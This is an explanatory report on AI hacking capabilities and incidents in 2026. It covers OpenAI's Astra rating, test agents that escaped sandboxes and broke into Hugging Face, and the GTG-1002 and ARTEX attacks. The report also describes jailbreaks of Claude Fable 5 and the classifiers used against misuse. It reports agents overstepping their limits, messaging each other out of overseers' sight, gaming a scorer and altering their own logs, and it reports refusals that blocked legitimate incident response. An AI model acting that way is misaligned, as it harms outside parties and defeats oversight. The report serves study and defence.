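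Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise may reflect a much better model, more spending on the search, or both. Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models to find flaws, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

A fair comparison would give old and new models the same budget. Anthropic has done something close to this by running each model once on about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs. Opus 4.6 caused at most 175 crashes at the lowest of five severity levels and about 100 at the next. Mythos Preview caused 595 at those two levels and gained full control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did. This suggests that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws, not just more heavily used. But the test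 gave the models the same number of runs, not the same budget, and it is private. Epoch AI thinks the practical gain in finding flaws may come mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgements of severity, which save people a lot of checking.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous abilities, rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention" or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra did.

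The perfect score on ExploitBench is the weakest of OpenAI's reasons. Astra may have remembered some answers, and OpenAI gave full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts gained control, so Astra may still fail often on a single attempt. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. On this version, Astra gained control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its exploits.

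OpenAI's own experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra combined previously unknown flaws into an attack that started when the browser opened a file. The attack escaped the browser's sandbox, which should have contained it, and ran Astra's commands on the computer itself.

This is good evidence that Astra can do what the first condition describes, but less clear evidence that it can do so in "many" systems. OpenAI describes success against one browser and one operating system, and names neither. It had to judge whether this was enough, and outsiders can't check that judgement. The company had some reason to be cautious about rating the model Critical, since the rating obliged it to add safeguards and restrict access. But a Critical rating is also good publicity for a model's ability, and sceptics suspected Anthropic of making its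 claims for publicity.

Some outside support comes from FrontierCyber, a test by the security company Irregular that uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws and no known way in. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra completed 63% of the easy tasks and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol did about equally well on both, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. Astra still failed most of the medium tasks, even though they involved ordinary products.

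## AI agents that broke into real systems during tests

To measure how well its model can hack, a company usually runs the model as an agent in a sandbox with some safeguards switched off, since refusals would hide what the model can do. The sandbox then has to make up for the missing safeguards. In several tests in 2026, the sandbox failed to contain the agents, and they reached computers belonging to people not involved in the tests.

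The best-documented case is from July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while attempting the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitGym. Both companies published reports. OpenAI also let a researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examine its records.

### Warning signs in May and June

OpenAI's research sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet, although some could browse through a controlled cache. Agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package service from JFrog, and let the sandboxes connect to it. Artifactory had internet access and fetched packages when agents requested them. Agents from many separate runs shared one login to the service.

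On 8 May, an agent in training got a spreadsheet task that relied on linked files it could not reach. After a long search for another solution, it tried to make Artifactory fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file on the service. On 12 May, a different agent, which needed a missing protein database, left a note on Artifactory asking any agent that had the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service worked as a message board. The shared login let them write files, so they needed no exploit to do this.

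By 26 May, agents had also used a vulnerability in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with information from the message board. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access around that time, but agents were still reaching the internet through Artifactory in June. On 26 June, agents attempting ExploitGym exploited another flaw to gain administrator rights from the shared login. They created administrator accounts for themselves and later installed add-ons that let them run commands on the service.

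The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff to a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. This looks like the clearest missed chance, because the responders had already identified the benchmark and the service that would be involved in July.

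The agents kept going for another week, until their activity overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July. Staff who investigated the outage found the unauthorised administrator access. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and set up a fresh copy without the shared login. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, before its incident-response leaders had understood how important the message board was. It now concedes that some of these early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

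### The break-in at Hugging Face

Agents were back on the internet within hours, this time through a previously unknown vulnerability in Artifactory. They also found a new way to leave messages on the rebuilt service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the new message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents acted as coordinators and assigned tasks to others, and the group developed rules for pausing or vetoing a risky step.

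Through the board, a discovery by one agent soon reached hundreds of others. On 9 July, agents took over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as a base for further work. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. On 10 July, an agent found the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

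Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw in how Hugging Face's servers process such files. A server returned some of its settings, including credentials for the company's production systems. That afternoon another agent used a second flaw to run commands on a server. Less than 13 hours later, according to OpenAI, the agents had administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of machines that a company manages together).

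In all, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took private data and credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging system. One agent changed a private repository and proposed adding the change to the main code, but the proposal was closed without being merged. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

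In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes the company's later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions recovered from 9 to 13 July, or roughly 160 an hour for four and a half days. Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed, but the failures did little to hinder the agents and a few successes were enough.

About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board took part in the attack. Among the 533 that had already spent at least four hours on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it.

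### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to pick out suspicious patterns in its security records. The company cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. Most of the agents had already stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, and METR could not find out why. Some of the decline in the attack may therefore have been unrelated to anyone's defences.

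The company disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. It had reconstructed the attack with an open-weight model because the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attackers' commands. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about a separate attack by its agents on OpenAI itself. The agents had used a published Linux flaw to gain root access to a machine, and they then took administrator control of an internal cluster. More than two and a half hours after the alert, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the runs about three hours after that.

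While cleaning up, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled credentials from OpenAI's list in response to its own break-in. On 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, this reply led OpenAI to connect them to the attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

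### The weaknesses the agents used

The attack depended on failures at both companies and on credentials that other people had left in public.

| Weakness | What it allowed | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service | Reaching the internet from a closed sandbox | A second network barrier that did not rely on the service |
| One package service, and at first one login, for many sandboxes | Messages between agents that should have been isolated | Separation between runs |
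| Working credentials on public web pages | Acting as a Hugging Face user | Quick discovery and cancellation of exposed credentials |
| Flaws in Hugging Face's dataset processing | Reading secrets and running code on production workers | Strict isolation for code that handles uploaded files |
| Accounts with excess permissions at Hugging Face | Moving from one worker to whole clusters | Accounts limited to the rights each job needs |
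| No firm rule for stopping a test | More than a week of further activity after the June alert | A duty to stop first and investigate afterwards |

OpenAI had several safeguards, and some worked. On 9 July, for example, an agent gained root access to the machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet, but the network controls blocked the connection. The agent then went through Artifactory. The sandbox and the network rules both made an exception for this flawed service, so they were not independent layers of defence.

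The June alert also worked, in that it reached people who then found the cause. Better detection would not have helped unless those people had also stopped the run.

### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI first said that the models were looking for solutions to ExploitGym and had inferred that Hugging Face might host them. METR's review gives more weight to a different motive. An agent passes a task by submitting the flag from its target. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything.

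The agents had read the published description of ExploitGym and expected its judge to reject flags obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool it rather than simply submitting the flags they had. Many attacked Hugging Face, hoping to learn how the scorer worked. Much of this effort was aimed at defeating a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't have. METR believes the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

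METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' past attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or past attempts for about 30%. Most agents had both motives, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. But METR's account suggests that keeping the answers off Hugging Face would not have removed the main attraction. Some agents also slightly altered the records of their own actions, apparently to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

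The numbers of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the findings about motive. METR's team had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. It therefore relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. The team caught several errors in the model's work and couldn't rule out that the model had misled it. OpenAI also chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

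### The causes OpenAI proposes

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their work. It adds that training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour.

The figures on impossible tasks are striking. No model has ever produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Compared with one of the other 700 tasks, a task from the unsolved group was more likely to come up by a factor of

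$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700}\approx 47.$$

An agent that solves its task can submit and stop, while one that can't solve it keeps working and has more time to discover the message board. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an impossible task makes an agent 47 times as likely to misbehave. Tasks that were never solved are also not the same as impossible tasks. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, but only 22% were never solved. One possible reason for the gap is that OpenAI's scorer accepted a flag however the agent had obtained it.

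Training may have made agents more inclined to look for ways around such tasks. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a mock social media site with a particular update time, but the site had no setting for the time. The agent discovered that its browser had root privileges, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time. It earned a reward, as had the agent that copied a hidden software library. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the internal model, it found that this kind of probing became more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have had, rose sharply.

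The leak in May might have been part of this training. The model behind the agents that built the July message board had trained while the earlier board and internet access were available. OpenAI erased the old messages when it rebuilt Artifactory, but agents quickly invented a new way to communicate. If the model had learned to look for such openings, closing one would not have stopped it from looking for others.

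Persistence is the hardest cause to remove, because customers want agents that keep working on difficult problems. OpenAI gave some agents far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow, to measure their maximum capability. Agents with larger budgets were more likely to join the message board. This could mean that working longer pushes a model towards forbidden methods, or just that a longer run offers more chances to find them.

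METR also found agents that ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks because the results would help other agents, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not have done. In one case, a coordinator told an agent to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", meaning the permanent loss of its target program. OpenAI normally trains models to cooperate through an official tool, and suspects that this training carried over to the message board. That would explain why agents with different tasks worked together so readily.

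OpenAI's evidence shows that these factors occurred together, but not how much each contributed. OpenAI could test this by running the same model on solvable tasks only, or by varying the reasoning budget on impossible tasks, with and without a message board. METR's review doesn't answer the question because it did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

### What the product safeguards changed

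After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by more than 99% when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of an OpenAI product instead of the brief, generic instructions used in research. OpenAI attributes this result to the ChatGPT setup in one part of its report and to the Codex setup in another.

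The hundredfold reduction suggests that ordinary instructions to stay within bounds have a real effect, but OpenAI does not give the original rate or the number of trials. If, for example, 10% of agents attack outside systems under the research instructions and 0.1% do so under the product's, ten agents in a run of 10,000 would still try. Even one can matter, because in July a single agent found credentials that supplied hundreds of others.

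The result also doesn't show that the models have lost the tendency, or that the product setup would withstand a user who wants the agent to misbehave. The models may be following clearer instructions, and the behaviour could return whenever a researcher leaves those instructions out, as happened in July.

OpenAI makes similar claims for two other safeguards. It says a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each transcript OpenAI tested. It also says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them after it knew what to look for. METR also thinks cyber classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though it did not test this.

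### Other tests that reached real systems

In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two more tests that had affected outsiders that summer, besides the break-in at Hugging Face. Outside organisations ran both tests. The table compares these cases with the two attacks that began in OpenAI's own sandboxes.

| Date and tester | Models | Safeguards | Error in the setup | Effect | Detected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
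| 8–13 July, OpenAI | Internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Cyber classifiers off | Flawed package service connected to the sandboxes | Break-in at Hugging Face; use of four accounts on other services | Hugging Face |
| 19 July, OpenAI | Internal research models | Cyber classifiers off | Unpatched Linux flaw; stolen keys left in storage | Administrator control of an OpenAI cluster | OpenAI |
| 25–28 July, AISI | GPT-5.6 Sol in 2 of 19 events, another company's models in 17 | Cyber classifiers off | Internet access on purpose, but no rules for its use | For GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorised accounts and exploit files on a public server | AISI |
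| Reported 29 July, Irregular | OpenAI models | Reduced | Internet access by mistake | Break-in at one real website | Irregular |

AISI asked agents to attack three simulated networks. It gave them internet access to download tools, as a human attacker would, and named several systems as out of bounds, but it didn't tell them what else they could do online. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public, and opened accounts with outside providers. Separately, it made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet, with files on it meant to exploit software in the simulated network. The plan didn't work, and there is no evidence that it affected anyone. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour.

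In Irregular's test, the agents were looking for hidden information on a fictional website. Irregular had told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and the fictional site happened to share a name with a real one. A model broke into the real site through a basic vulnerability, apparently believing the site was part of the exercise, and then found and used credentials for the site. Irregular has reported related incidents with other companies' models in the same environment.

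All four cases took place with safeguards reduced, so they are poor evidence of how often the same models would break into real systems when used in a product. They are better evidence of weaknesses in sandboxes, which ranged from a zero-day to a simple configuration error. Only some of these required a very capable model to exploit.

### Careless tests or models that exceed their authority

The tests alone could be to blame for these incidents. The testers ordered hacking agents to break into systems, removed safeguards that might have stopped them, and left them a way out of the test. Irregular's case fits this explanation well. The model did roughly what its instructions asked, and the tester's mistake turned an exercise into a real attack. Even a model that fully respected its limits could have done the same if it had been misinformed about where they were.

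The attack on Hugging Face is harder to explain this way, because many agents recognised that they had gone beyond the task. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it." METR found that ethical objections rarely changed what agents did. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did. One reason was that they saw no easy way to report anything. A better test could have provided one, although METR's figures suggest that few agents would have used it.

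One agent refused to join the attack, judging it malicious. Another planned to ask a dataset's owner for access by email, but dropped the idea after a fellow agent objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to get into a system. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune that every destructive command the agents sent to its cloud services was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. He concluded that the agents weren't trying to break things. But a dry run can also reveal what a stolen credential permits, so the dry runs may have served as reconnaissance as well as a precaution.

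The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. This makes it less likely that a flaw in one company's test fully explains this incident. But the total includes both serious and minor behaviour, and calculating a rate would also require the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

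The agents got out because of careless design, which in Irregular's case explains nearly everything that happened. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' reasoning is strong evidence that they also kept pursuing a goal past limits they had recognised. OpenAI's later experiments with its product instructions suggest that this tendency depends heavily on the setup, so a model that stays within its limits in one test may exceed them in another.

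## Stopping people from using AI models to attack software

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to, but some people deliberately use AI models to break into systems, whether to spy for a government or to steal data and sell it. Developers have more ways to prevent attacks that people request, because they can refuse the requests, monitor the attacker's account, and decide who gets access to the model.

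### What GTG-1002 did with Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

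The attackers had built software that divided each intrusion into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also claimed to work for security companies and convinced Claude that it was helping with defensive tests.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Very little | Built the software, chose the targets, invented the cover story |
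| Exploring the target | Scanned networks and listed the services on them | Checked the results before the next step |
| Breaking in | Found flaws, then wrote and tested exploits (1–4 hours in one example) | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2–10 minutes) |
| Moving through the network | Collected credentials and tried them on other systems | Approved the use of the credentials |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value (2–6 hours in one example) | Approved what to take (5–20 minutes) |

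Someone who spends ten minutes checking each hour of Claude's work could supervise six intrusions at once. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken about ten people, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Klein also said that the hardest part was building the software, which people did. The 80–90% figure covers tactical work during the intrusions, so it probably leaves out much of the most skilled human work.

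Claude also made things up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check everything.

Outsiders could verify little of this. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the techniques were all familiar and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces that help other defenders recognise an attack. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that nobody outside the company knew which tasks AI had sped up and which ordinary tools could have done just as well.

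Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group asked why the model gave these attackers what they wanted "90% of the time" when other people can't get the same results, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. He seems to misread the figure, which is Claude's share of the work, not the share of requests it accepted. Anthropic gives no refusal rate, though, which would have been useful. Easterly's objection is harder to answer. Anthropic can tell from its own records that Claude did a lot of the work, but not how much worse the attackers would have done with older software.

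### ARTEX and other attacks in 2026

By late 2026, evidence of AI-assisted attacks no longer came mainly from the companies that make the models. Much of it concerned ARTEX, an open-source program for penetration testing, which means attacking a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. Its creator published it in July 2026, and it relies on whichever models the operator connects. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August, and that some had gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting a victim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026).

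In the best-documented case, someone stole data from South Korean financial companies in September and October. The attacker left configuration files and session histories in open directories, where the security company CrowdStrike found them. ARTEX, running mainly on a DeepSeek model, found the vulnerabilities and compromised specific services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). The attacker asked Claude where to sell the data, but also used Claude Code with models from two other companies, so traces of Claude Code don't prove that a Claude model did the hacking.

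CrowdStrike was only moderately confident that the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money. Its evidence includes a CV that the user had asked Claude to write, listing age, education and home town (The Business Times, *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*, 2026). The FBI estimates that the attacker stole the data of about 67,000 people.

Other ARTEX campaigns had many more targets than known victims. Microsoft says the China-aligned group Storm-0940 tried to enter more than 2,250 customer environments after compromising a backup service. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 that the group had compromised, or about 7%, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026). Some news reports counted all the targets as victims. CrowdStrike linked another Chinese group to attacks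 on more than 200 organisations, at least nine of them successful. Most attempts seem to have failed, but a low success rate matters less when software reduces the effort each attempt takes.

South Korean police also arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The group used ARTEX in most of the attacks and stole about 8.2 million records in total.

Evidence from developers covers more kinds of misuse, but only misuse they caught. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% had used AI for offensive tooling such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers later operations, up to August 2026. According to CyberScoop (2026), these operations include a Russian-aligned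 espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and new, and says they "aren't typical misuse", according to WDBO.

AI's role in an attack is often uncertain. In October 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in the programming language PHP and gained root access on 24 firewalls. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026) reports that investigators found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' machines, but no direct evidence that AI wrote the exploit. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded ARTEX agents on its decoy systems, but couldn't verify what the agents claimed to have achieved elsewhere. Claude's false claims in the GTG-1002 campaign are a good reason to doubt agents'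 unverified claims.

### The outages of November 2026

Several important US systems failed within six days in November 2026. NDTV's *4 Major Tech Outages In A Week* lists a Microsoft outage on the 12th, a nationwide halt to flights on the 13th, disruption at major banks on the 16th, and the failure of a classified internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) on the 17th. Nobody has established that any of these was a break-in, though many people suspected a wave of AI-assisted break-ins.

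Microsoft blamed an earlier network upgrade and said the problem was "not related to cyber or AI". JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. The Federal Aviation Administration found that routers in two states had flooded its systems with data, but it had not announced why, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the outages did not appear to come from a coordinated cyberattack, according to Hot Air's *WSJ* (2026).

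The NSA outage is the only one publicly linked to AI, and the link is indirect. Clayton said the agency was installing patches for a vulnerability that researchers had found with a lot of help from AI. Experts quoted in CNA's *Patching in the AI age* (2026) think hurried patching was probably a major factor in other outages too. This is plausible, but Microsoft's explanation for one of the four outages contradicts it. Most of these statements come from organisations that would rather not admit to a hack, so they don't rule out hacking. Still, even the security writer Nicole Perlroth, who warned of an approaching "vulnpocalypse", was hearing that faulty updates had caused most of the trouble.

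### When a defender and an attacker ask for the same thing

A safeguard can't determine from the freelancer's request whether the bookshop has hired her. This is also true if she asks for an exploit, because the code a defender uses to prove that a flaw is serious can also be used by an attacker to break in.

A safeguard therefore has to judge which kinds of work help attackers more than defenders. After Claude Fable 5 returned from its suspension in July 2026, Anthropic published the four categories that its cyber classifiers try to tell apart:

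| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, hiding from security software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, privilege escalation, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
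| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Penetration testing is an ordinary job, but it falls in the second row because its purpose is to imitate an attack. Some prohibited techniques also have defensive uses, but Anthropic blocks them because they can do so much harm and are so common in real attacks.

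The classifiers' treatment of vulnerability finding is a compromise. Anthropic thinks defenders usually gain more than attackers when someone finds a flaw and reports it responsibly. But an attacker can build an exploit from a public report, or from a patch that shows what the flaw was, so the classifiers are meant to stop the model from generating exploits automatically. They are also meant to block searches for very complex flaws that normally only top experts can find. This boundary moves as other companies release better models, and work that Fable 5 refuses today may become acceptable once the same help is widely available elsewhere.

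### Refusals, classifiers, monitoring and identity

GTG-1002 got past refusal training with a false story, because Claude could not check who its users worked for. Dividing the work into small tasks also hid its purpose from any safeguard that evaluated each request separately.

Fable 5's classifiers mostly ignore the reasons users give, which may be false. A request for a working exploit should trigger them whether or not the user claims to be a penetration tester. The system then tells the user and sends the request to a less capable model (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Honest testers therefore lose access along with attackers. This approach also does little about tasks that look harmless on their own.

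Account monitoring can catch some attackers by looking at many requests together. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of an honest security tester's requests and 3% of an attacker's. A single flag is very weak evidence that a user is an attacker. But after 1,000 requests, the tester will have about 10 flags and the attacker about 30. A developer that reviews every account with at least 20 flags would catch about 98% of such attackers and would review only about 1 in 300 such testers.

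An attacker can weaken this method by spreading the work over 20 accounts, each with only one or two flags, unless the developer can link the accounts. Speed is also a problem, since GTG-1002 made multiple requests per second at its busiest, a rate at which 1,000 requests could take a few minutes. Anthropic detected the campaign and then spent ten days working out its full extent, banning accounts as it identified them.

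Monitoring also needs records. Anthropic keeps data from Fable 5 customers for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and admits that this policy strains its relations with customers. It used the records of the 832 banned accounts to update its classifiers and probes. According to Anthropic (2026), high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones more in how they coordinate the work than in their technical skill.

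Identity checks could provide some of the missing information about who is asking, but someone who steals a verified customer's credentials also gains the trust given to that customer. The ARTEX agents on Amazon's decoy systems were looking for credentials to commercial AI models, and attackers used stolen keys to pay for further searches.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered with fewer safeguards to a small group of partners for defensive security work. In the month before the launch, the company doubled the number of staff working on safeguards.

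At 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the security concern, and most of what is public about the government's reasoning comes from Anthropic. According to Anthropic, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

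There is a reasonable case for acting on such a report. Anthropic had at first considered models of this class too dangerous to release, and only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's abilities. By the third day, the government knew of a way to bypass some of those safeguards and couldn't be sure that the same method wouldn't unlock much more dangerous abilities. The damage from a major attack might also last much longer than a suspension, which can be lifted within weeks.

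Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. It later tested eight other models, and all of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the exploit demonstration. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that if every company had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

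Anthropic has the better argument about the technique if its tests were sound. It also reports that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But these tests don't fully address the worry about jailbreaks that nobody had found yet. In its first statement, Anthropic also described the technique as asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and didn't mention the exploit demonstration that appears in its later account.

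The directive was also an odd remedy for a jailbreak. A US citizen could have used the same technique as a foreigner, and the suspension took Mythos 5 away from the partners who were using it for defence.

The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension, with a new classifier trained to block the reported technique. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, so the new classifier probably changed little about what an attacker could get from this technique.

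The classifier's extra false positives mattered more to ordinary programmers. In *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, Zheng (2026) advised customers of the cloud company Vercel to have another model ready.

### Scoring how bad a jailbreak is

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious the jailbreak was. In July Anthropic published a draft scale, which it had been developing with companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

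- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many kinds of target or attack does it work on?
- How little effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find or obtain the technique?

The sum of the scores determines the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, which ranges from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Developers may raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it for a jailbreak that works only once but lets someone find a critical flaw in widely used software, because its narrowness keeps the total score low.

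Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover it then would have been serious. The same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today, because every scanner can detect the flaw. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would also get CJS-0.

Measuring a jailbreak's severity against existing tools helps a developer decide which jailbreaks most need its attention, but it is a worse guide to how much danger the public is in. If one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every other company's models become less severe on this scale, even though attackers are better off. The developer also benefits from a low score, so someone else should check which tools it used for comparison.

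### What refusals cost defenders

Hugging Face found that cyber safeguards can hinder defenders when a leading US model refused to help its responders analyse the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The model couldn't distinguish a defender examining an exploit from an attacker using one, according to Express Computer's *When the sandbox breaks* (2026). The responders instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. They also chose it because they could run it themselves, which kept the attackers' data and the exposed credentials inside the company.

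Travis Lelle, an engineer at GuidePoint Security, complained that attackers' agents face almost no restrictions while the best defensive tools are "locked behind guardrails that cannot understand context". In this case, the safeguards had stopped legitimate users from using their preferred tool while they were dealing with a real intrusion.

Anthropic's categories, published around the time of the break-in, list incident response, log analysis and malware study as benign, so Anthropic would count it as a mistake if a Fable 5 classifier blocked this work. The rule is hard to apply because a responder has to paste in the same malicious code that an attacker might want to improve. Some ARTEX intrusions take under three hours, so even a short delay while responders look for another model could matter.

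Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the GTG-1002 campaign, which shows how useful a strong model can be for investigating attacks. A security team can test in advance whether its chosen model will analyse real malware, and keep an open-weight model ready in case the first model refuses.

### Giving trusted users more access

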